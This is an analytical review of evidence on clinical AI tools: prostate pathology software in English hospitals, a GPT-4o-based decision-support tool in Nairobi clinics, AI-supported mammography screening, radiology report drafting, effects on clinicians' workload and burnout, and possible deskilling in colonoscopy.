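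At hospital B, two pathologists report every case in time for the meeting where doctors plan treatment. The meeting date sets the pace, so faster reading cannot bring the report forward much. At hospital C, the average reporting time fell by almost as much as at hospital A, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. The University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, mentions quicker reports in "some centres", but only one of the three hospitals had a statistically significant reduction.

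### How far can the results be trusted?

The comparisons of staining and turnaround are between different patients seen months apart, so the measured effect of the AI includes the effect of anything else that changed at a hospital in the meantime. At hospital C, for example, only two of the four pathologists in the concurrent phase had taken part in the baseline.

The participants were specialists with an interest in AI. Of the six consultants who answered the first survey, five had more than 16 years' experience. Browning and colleagues expect general pathologists, who report most prostate biopsies, to benefit more. They may well be right, since earlier tests of the software found larger gains for generalists. But generalists may find it harder to reject a wrong flag, as the trainee radiologists in Munich did with aneurysms.

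The study compared the AI's results with final reports that the AI had influenced. At hospital A, the AI's specificity rose from 59% in the second-read phase to 90% in the concurrent phase, although the software had not changed. Browning and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the small number of benign cases. But the confidence intervals (42% to 74% and 80% to 96%) do not overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

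Pathologists who saw the output from the start may simply have agreed with it more often. The cases also seem to have differed, since the software cleared 12% of hospital A's cases in the earlier phase and 18% in the later one. An expert panel that had not seen the AI's output could have told the two explanations apart, but the investigators decided that convening one would delay patients' reports.

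Paige, which makes the software, helped design the study and write the paper. One author worked for Paige at the time and another still does. The company took no part in the analysis, and a government award paid for the study. The study's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), lists changed reports as the main outcome and the time and tests needed as a secondary one, so the investigators did not pick these measures after seeing the results. The entry also records that the University of Oxford classed the project as a service evaluation, which is neither research nor a clinical trial. The hospitals therefore did not need outside ethical review or patients' consent.

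### Scanners, connections and outages

The investigators excluded 47 of 1,660 cases, 14 of them because the AI was unavailable or had not received the slides. Some other cases had to be scanned again before the AI could read them. The team also dealt with blurred images, corrupted files, unstable networks and failed logins. It did not record these problems systematically, so they affected at least 14 cases and possibly more. The turnaround figures also leave out cases the AI never read, which a hospital would still have to report.

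Each hospital connected the software differently. Hospital A's pathologists opened it directly from the laboratory's record system, which a local IT team had adapted. Another hospital exported its images overnight, and its pathologists looked up the results in Paige's own viewer. The third hospital's pathologists read all of these cases in that viewer. If the results are not ready when a pathologist starts reading, the pathologist must wait or read without them. The only hospital where turnaround time fell significantly had the closest connection, but it also had the most cases in the study.

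### A language model in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, advises clinicians who see patients of every age with almost any complaint, whereas the Articulate Pro pathologists were specialists working on one type of biopsy. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and records more than 1,000 visits a day, introduced AI Consult in February 2024. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often have no senior colleague to ask.

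In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to ask for advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians mostly asked when a case seemed difficult and skipped the tool when it seemed familiar. Advice was therefore unlikely to reach clinicians who were confident but wrong.

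In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used this version. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians had wholly or partly adopted 67 of these. Follow-up found no patient who had been harmed. In 118 visits, the advice removed a risk present in the clinician's own notes.

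Penda's staff had earlier audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by their standards, they would almost certainly have found some. The two groups of reviewers must have meant different things by "harmful", or the advice had changed a great deal between reviews.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis. It checks the record and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

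### Forty thousand visits

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied about 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. The clinic network randomly gave the AI tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software checked the records but showed the clinicians nothing. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

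In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. These rates are high partly because the physicians who rated the visits counted any clinically meaningful shortcoming, including missing advice to the patient. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They also saw only the notes, which were longer when clinicians had the tool, and a fuller note can make the same care look better.

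Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. Among those who answered the phone, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

### The alerts that clinicians left red

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a serious alert unresolved. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts was making almost no difference.

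Some clinicians had not seen the alerts in time. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, a problem that had not appeared in earlier testing. Penda's engineers rewrote the code, and the average response then took less than three seconds. Other clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late to change the prescription. Managers coached them to write notes during the visit.

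In March, Penda also began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers told each clinician with the tool how their left-in-red rate ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period. Coaching may have caused much of this improvement, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of the software fixes, the revised instructions and the clinicians' additional practice.

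The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check also fell from 45% to 35%, but only in the AI group. The investigators think clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, though the clinicians may also have learned which details to type to avoid an alert.

A falling left-in-red rate means that clinicians' final diagnoses agree with the software more often, which helps patients only if the software is right. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red and in 21% where it was left in green, so the alerts were informative. But the physicians found no error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. A manager who urges clinicians to clear every alert is therefore also urging some to abandon a sound judgement.

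The delays and missing alerts may have mattered for at least one patient. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician in the AI group. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because alerts were not yet appearing reliably. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician in the other group, where the software generated similar alerts but did not display them. Penda's reviewers thought both deaths might have been preventable.

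### A randomised trial of patients' recovery

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured whether patients got better. It randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

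Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The mix of clinics differed between the groups, and one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group but 401 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The investigators had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The result is compatible with a smaller benefit than that, or none.

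Physicians again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool. This result is the headline of the press release, NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Measures that depended less on the quality of the notes showed little change. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, and new diagnoses of high blood pressure were about equally common in both groups.

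A panel also examined 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, which clinicians could not miss. It judged 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought 72% of these responses were unjustified. The trial offered no incentives for following the advice.

Two features of the trial may have hidden some benefit. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool. A configuration error also temporarily gave some control clinicians access to the tool, but this affected only 45 visits.

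An average can also hide rare cases where the tool makes a large difference. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect in an infant whom she would otherwise have sent home. If the tool makes such a difference once in several thousand visits, a trial of this size would not detect it.

### What each deployment asked of staff

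Most of the extra work in Articulate Pro went into finding out what the AI did. Pathologists trained on about 20 example cases, entered detailed data, and took more than a third of second-read cases to a colleague or back to the laboratory. Dropping compulsory adjudication in the concurrent phase removed much of this burden. A department short of pathologists will be tempted to start with concurrent reading, as hospital C more or less did.

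At Penda, the extra work continued with every patient. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many alerts. At that difference, a clinician who sees 30 patients a day would need about 100 more minutes. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The tool may have become quicker to use, or clinicians may have spent less time on its advice once nobody was coaching them. Penda also needed engineers, coaches and managers who could review thousands of AI responses a day, and it had used electronic records since 2017. A clinic without these could get much less from the same model.

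The two organisations also handled disagreement with the AI differently. In the second-read phase, a pathologist who disagreed with the software had to get new evidence from a stain or a colleague. At Penda, clinicians could ignore alerts, but managers counted the unresolved ones and encouraged clinicians to leave fewer. Penda's approach costs less and suits a clinic with no specialist to consult, but it gives clinicians no independent way to find out when the AI is wrong.

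At least two of the three English hospitals are keeping Paige Prostate for routine use. Robert Korom of Penda told Time that the organisation probably wouldn't want its clinicians to work entirely without AI Consult. Once every clinician in an organisation has such a tool, there is no unaided group for comparison, and the organisation will find it harder to tell whether the software is still helping.

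## Does diagnostic AI reduce workload?

Researchers who study diagnostic AI use "workload" to mean at least four things: the number of times clinicians examine a case, the time each reading takes, the turnaround time including the hours a case spends waiting, and how demanding clinicians say the work feels. An AI system can improve one of these and worsen another. Software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue shortens the wait for those patients, but other patients wait longer and the radiologist still has the same number of scans to read. The 30 hours saved at one Articulate Pro hospital were turnaround time, not pathologists' working time.

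The first two quantities together give the total time spent reading:

total reading time = number of readings × average time per reading

AI can therefore save time by removing readings or by shortening them. The evidence that it can remove them is much stronger.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, software called Transpara helped decide whether a mammogram needed one reader or two.

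*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale designed to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Earlier studies of the same software had found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers among those scored 10, so the second reader's time went to the group where most cancers were expected.

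The radiologists saw the score for every mammogram, but the software marked suspicious areas only on those scored 8, 9 or 10, about 30% of the total. The radiologists first read these images without the marks. Lång and colleagues limited the marks because too many could disturb the reading or cause false alarms. A single radiologist read each of the other mammograms, about 70% of the total, with a low score and no marks.

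The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
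|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, a result the design almost guaranteed. If a tenth of mammograms get two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, which is 45% fewer. Sending scores 8 to 10 to two readers would have saved about 35%. The trial was needed to find out whether women were worse off without the second reading.

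Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% interval 9% to 51%). Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The number of healthy women recalled hardly changed.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a screen read as normal. Doctors generally find these cancers at a later stage, and radiologists missed some of them at screening. The trial used a non-inferiority test, with a limit set in advance of at most 20% more interval cancers than with double reading. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the double-reading group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI procedure narrowly passed because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20.

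The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's subtitle, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the count but implies more certainty than the trial supports.

It is also unclear how much the extra detections helped patients. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening round. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and finding them earlier may have helped those women. Some might never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis may also explain part of the higher sensitivity, because any overdiagnosed cancers count as correct detections.

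MASAI measured workload by counting readings, although DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography* reported a saving of time. Radiologists might read a mammogram more slowly when they know that no colleague will look at it, but the average reading would have had to take 79% longer to cancel the saving, which seems very unlikely. The count already includes the AI group's 65 additional consensus meetings, in which two radiologists reassess a difficult case.

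All the reading took place at one unit in Malmö. Of its 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read mammograms alone. A department short of experienced breast radiologists can't assume that single reading would be as safe there.

### PRAIM and the value of a removed reading

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, is larger than MASAI but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared mammograms that at least one of two radiologists had read with AI support against mammograms that both had read without it. Two radiologists read every mammogram, so the AI did not reduce the number of readings.

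Vara's software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If the radiologist had judged a highly suspicious mammogram normal, the software alerted them. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have cancer.

After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. The unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, and the AI group contained more mammograms that the software classified as normal, so the unadjusted comparison probably understates the benefit. The adjusted comparison is better, but it depends on the statistical model having captured why radiologists chose to use the AI or not. Vara employees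 were among the investigators.

PRAIM's timings are useful mainly as a rough guide to how much time removing a reading would save. The mean reading time was 39 seconds for mammograms that the software tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others. This difference doesn't show that the tag saved time, because normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway and the team could not time readings done without AI.

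At 39 seconds each, the 48,444 readings avoided in MASAI would have taken about 525 hours. That is about half a year of one UK consultant's reporting time, at roughly 20 hours a week, across 53,000 women screened. The saving is worthwhile, but it is much less than 44% of a breast radiologist's working week, because that week also includes examining recalled women and doing biopsies.

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a more radical change in which no radiologist reads the mammograms tagged as normal. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. In the real study, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group's normal-tagged mammograms, and nobody would have found these at that screening in the simulation.

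Removing the normal mammograms would leave the AI group with 59% fewer mammograms to read but, based on the mean times above, would cut reading time by only about 46%. The average time per mammogram would rise from about 50 seconds to 67, and the radiologist would have fewer easy cases between the difficult ones.

A British simulation in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows a similar gap. Replacing the second human reader with Google's software cut reading time by only 32%, even though it removed one of the two initial readings. Some of the difference probably comes from cases where the AI and the first reader disagreed and another person had to decide. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a 33.5% reduction in reading workload in routine Danish screening.

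### Why an extra output may not save time

When AI removes a reading, the radiologist who would have done it is free for that time. When AI adds a mark or a score to a reading that still takes place, the saving depends on what the clinician can safely skip:

time saved = less time spent searching and writing − time spent checking the AI

The clinician remains responsible for the whole image, so the first term can be small. Every false alarm adds to the second.

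AI may save only a little time on chest X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds, saving less than eight hours in total. All the saving came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing, where the average fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Where the AI found something, reading took about as long without AI (18.4 seconds) as with it (18.6 seconds).

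Radiologists may have saved time on apparently normal images by avoiding unnecessary searches. They may also have searched less because the software had flagged nothing, which is how omission errors happen. Investigators can't distinguish between these explanations from reading times alone, so those who measure only time could mistake a loss of safety for a gain in efficiency.

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* (2026) describes a Technical University of Munich study in which five radiologists with one to six years' experience read X-rays from 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial products. Three of the five were faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case. None of the products consistently improved accuracy, and some led to more false positives, yet four of the five radiologists felt more confident with AI.

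Results for more complex scans are mixed. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, analysed 185,044 chest CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had introduced software for finding lung nodules. Across both hospitals, drafting a report took 0.86 minutes longer with the AI. One hospital had no significant change. At the other, the software was saving time by the second year, so a short trial there could have misled the hospital about its long-term value. The result suggests that hospitals should not plan on savings in the first year.

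In a German study of 91 prostate MRI cases, the average reading time rose 47%, from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, after one radiology department introduced detection software. If MASAI's readings had slowed by as much, the AI group would still have spent about 18% less time reading than the standard group, because it had far fewer readings.

### Drafted reports

Software that drafts the report is meant to save time on writing rather than searching. The radiologist edits the draft, much as a senior doctor corrects a trainee's report. The potential gain is large if writing takes up most of the day, as vendors say it does. A co-founder of Rad AI told Imaging Technology News that reporting had taken up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day, and according to the article, the company's product saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. That saving is a vendor's figure, and independent measurements vary more.

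In Acosta, Dogra and colleagues' *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three readers reported 20 chest CT scans, sometimes starting from a standard template and sometimes from a draft. With drafts, the median reporting time fell 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. Although the team had planted errors in half of the drafts, the final reports had slightly fewer clinically significant errors with drafts (0.27 per report) than without (0.38).

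The accuracy result is encouraging but weak. With about 30 reports in each condition, these averages represent roughly 8 errors in one condition and 11 in the other. The drafts were also simulated, with a language model putting findings from the original human reports into a template. Apart from the planted errors, they were probably better than drafts a real system would produce from the images. Four investigators worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI.

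*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes a later study, which used drafts that a model had written from the chest X-rays themselves. Average writing time fell from 114 to 105 seconds, a 7.8% reduction that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). One radiologist saved 27%, another saved 11%, and the third took 9% longer, though the last two changes were not statistically significant. An average saving can therefore be a poor guide to how much time a particular radiologist will save.

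Part of the reason may be that the radiologist can't tell in advance which drafts are good. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which raters accepted 70.5% of preliminary chest X-ray reports written by AI and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. Because about three in ten of the AI reports weren't acceptable, the radiologist has to check all of them.

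AI could also save time for the senior doctors who review junior radiologists' reports, by making those reports better. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote better reports than those who worked alone, with average quality scores of 4.36 and 4.12. A senior radiologist then reviewed and finalised every report. A study that timed only the juniors would miss any time saved during this review.

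### A 90% reduction in Singapore

The largest time savings come from a hospital in Singapore, reported in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026). Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays, first in their usual way and then, at least four weeks later, with AI. The AI sorted the queue by urgency and listed its findings, which the radiologist accepted or rejected to build the report. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and the mean turnaround time from 876 minutes to 82.

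Several features of the design probably exaggerate these savings. The radiologists had seen every X-ray before, and the AI session always came second. Two systems recorded the times, and the first seems to have rounded them to whole minutes. In the second session, the radiologists also had to use the report-building tool, which they could have ignored in ordinary practice.

The turnaround figure is the least reliable. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of a radiologist's reporting session, so it excludes the wait between the X-ray and the session. At two minutes each, 1,054 reports take about 35 hours, or little more than four hours for each of the eight radiologists. An average turnaround of more than 14 hours in the first session must include long periods when the radiologists were not reporting these X-rays. Much of the reduction may come from the way the sessions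 were organised, and a hospital should not expect patients' waiting time to fall by 90%.

The reordering did work as intended. In the second session, the median turnaround was 19 minutes for the 28 X-rays the AI classed as critical and 64 minutes for those it classed as normal. In the first session, urgency made no significant difference to turnaround.

The study did not measure accuracy. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 47% of cases, which Sridharan and colleagues take as a sign that the radiologists were still thinking for themselves. This is fair evidence about commission errors, but the evidence on omission errors is less reassuring, since radiologists added a finding the AI had not flagged in only 3% of cases. The median report on an X-ray the AI had classed as normal took 12 seconds. That may be enough if the AI rarely misses anything, but the study can't establish that.

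### How demanding the work feels

Clinicians can find work easier without finishing it sooner. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals. Most used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task on factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort.

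Thirteen of the studies tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, the only kind of tool for which Gong and colleagues pooled results. Across three studies that compared clinicians before and after adoption, the odds of burnout were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.86). The range expected in a new setting is much wider, 0.06 to 3.82, so another hospital could see no benefit, or even harm.

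One of the randomised trials in the review shows that physicians can feel less burdened without saving significant time. It gave 238 physicians one of two note-writing products or neither. One product reduced documentation time by 9.5%, and the other made no significant difference. Physicians reported a much lighter task load with both, and the drop was larger with the product that had not significantly reduced documentation time.

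These results may not apply to diagnostic AI. A doctor can check a drafted note against a conversation that has just taken place, but a radiologist has to search the scan to check a finding. Gong and colleagues found only three studies of imaging AI and three of other decision support, which were too varied to pool, and none involved pathologists. They rated this evidence as very low certainty.

The six studies had mixed results. In the German MRI study, reading took longer but the radiologists' ratings of their workload did not change significantly. Gong and colleagues describe this as an increase in workload, which confuses reading time with felt burden. Staff in an American children's emergency department rated their workload at 43 out of 100 before the hospital introduced an AI sepsis alert and 57 afterwards. But in two simulations, decision tools made the work feel easier, including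 one that helped clinicians decide on blood transfusions after major injuries. Alerts that interrupt clinicians may add to their burden, while advice on a decision they already face may reduce it, but six small studies are not enough to establish this.

### The burnout survey

The largest study of AI use and burnout among radiologists is a Chinese survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*. Of the 7,520 radiologists invited, 6,726 (89%) replied, an unusually high rate. The investigators weighted the answers so that the 3,017 AI users resembled the 3,709 non-users in age, sex, region and other recorded characteristics. Parikh and Lexa report the result as burnout in 40.9% of users and 38.6% of non-users. Burnout was also more common among radiologists who used AI more, and those with heavy workloads or little enthusiasm for AI had an additional risk.

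The survey was cross-sectional: it measured AI use and burnout at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Overloaded departments have the most reason to buy AI, so workload could have caused both the burnout and the AI use. The link between burnout and heavier AI use doesn't rule this out, since the busiest radiologists may also use AI most. Weighting can correct only for differences that the investigators recorded.

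The gap of 2.3 percentage points is also small. Parikh and Lexa give a p-value below 0.001, but a simple calculation from the group sizes gives a gap of about 1.9 standard errors, or a p-value of roughly 0.05. The weighting may explain part of the discrepancy. The survey is decent evidence that buying AI does not by itself cure burnout, but weak evidence that AI causes it.

### What happens to the saved minutes

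If AI does save a department time, managers could let radiologists spend longer on difficult cases, take proper breaks or go home on time, or they could assign them more cases. Can and Nawabi (2026), in *Between automation and alienation*, warn that efficiency gains can turn into productivity targets, leaving radiologists with more cases and the same time pressure. They suggest protected breaks or workload caps where AI removes the easy cases and leaves radiologists with continuous difficult ones.

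The evidence for relief comes mainly from note-writing software. In two randomised trials, doctors who used it reported less exhaustion from work. But most of these doctors had volunteered to try a new product, and follow-up lasted 12 weeks in one trial and 24 in the other, which may be too short for employers to have filled the saved time with extra appointments.

The evidence that AI leads to higher quotas is mostly testimony and economic reasoning. American practices that pay by volume give radiologists a direct incentive to fill saved time with more scans. Can and Nawabi write that studies suggest the gains will go to institutions and investors more than to employed clinicians, but they cite a perspective article for this, not a measurement. In May 2026, the news site Issue Number One reported that radiologists were increasingly expected to review more images in less time because of AI.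 Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who describes himself as an AI optimist, told the site: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI."

Growth in scans could also use up the saved time, even if no manager raised a quota. In the UK, the number of complex scans is growing about two percentage points a year faster than the consultant workforce. If software cut the reporting time for every complex scan by 8%, similar to the saving in the X-ray drafting study, this gap would cancel the saving in about four years. A saving of 24%, as in the CT pilot, would last about 14 years. Radiologists might feel little relief in either case, but without the software they would have even less time per scan.

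Where patients wait weeks for a report, using the time AI saves to read another scan may do more good than giving the radiologist a longer break. But a department could count the same minutes twice, once as time for checking the AI and again as time for extra cases, which would leave radiologists no more time to notice the AI's mistakes.

None of the imaging studies described here tracked how clinicians used the time saved. MASAI reported the reduction in radiologists' readings, but not what the radiologists did instead. A hospital could find out at little cost by recording cases per session, minutes per case and hours worked before it introduces the software and for a year or two afterwards. If cases per session rise as fast as minutes per case fall, the software has increased output without giving clinicians any relief.

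## What harms can build up with long use?

Most of the experiments on over-reliance lasted a few hours, which is too short to show what happens to clinicians who work with an AI for months or years. They may lose skill, stop responding to alerts, or fail to notice that the software has become less accurate, and their hospital may come to depend on the software. Researchers have measured changes in clinicians' unaided performance, with conflicting results, and how often some alerts are wrong. The claims that clinicians would overlook a gradual decline in the software's accuracy, or that a thinly staffed department would struggle without the software, rest mostly on inference.

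### Do clinicians get worse without the AI?

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with an aid. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

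*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. After the introduction, AI was used or not depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked with it on some days and without it on others. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

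The caseload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. The doctors may have hurried, but the investigators had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, and the adjustment for age only separated people under 60 from everyone else. But more of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate.

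The doctors' detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved before the AI arrived, although randomised trials generally find that this kind of software raises detection. The data fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall has nothing to do with skill. It is also possible, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that the doctors had become worse and the AI made up only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues add that trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group also use it on other days.

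Much of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall drop would have been about two points instead of six. A very high rate over three months is often partly luck, so some decline was likely anyway.

It would also be odd for such experienced doctors to lose a skill this quickly. They averaged about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies each (734 in total), plus some practice cases that the investigators left out. If the AI did cause the fall, reduced concentration on days without it seems more likely than lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

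Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no deskilling in a larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after its removal. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
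|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's polyp detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. That range includes a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

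Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's investigators, think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this less convincing. A hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors presumably alternated between working with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did. Their unaided detection did not decline, but practice over those three years could have improved their skills enough to hide a loss.

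The Polish result is therefore a reason for concern but not an established effect. Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating in a reply printed alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). The letter writers argue that a doctor who practises one task less may be putting the effort into others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this shift becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the ability to work without the AI. That is a fair point, although the Polish study did not measure whether anything else improved.

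None of these studies involved pathologists. The closest evidence from pathology is the Articulate Pro case, in which a pathologist delayed ordering a stain because the AI was about to give its opinion, but one case cannot show a lasting change.

### Trainees

Experienced doctors can lose skills, and trainees may never acquire them if AI does the task from the start. Educators call this second problem never-skilling. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) also describes mis-skilling, in which students learn an AI's errors as facts, and reports that there are few data on any of these risks. Radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* worried that residents who always had AI support would not develop diagnostic intuition, but mostly described this as a future problem.

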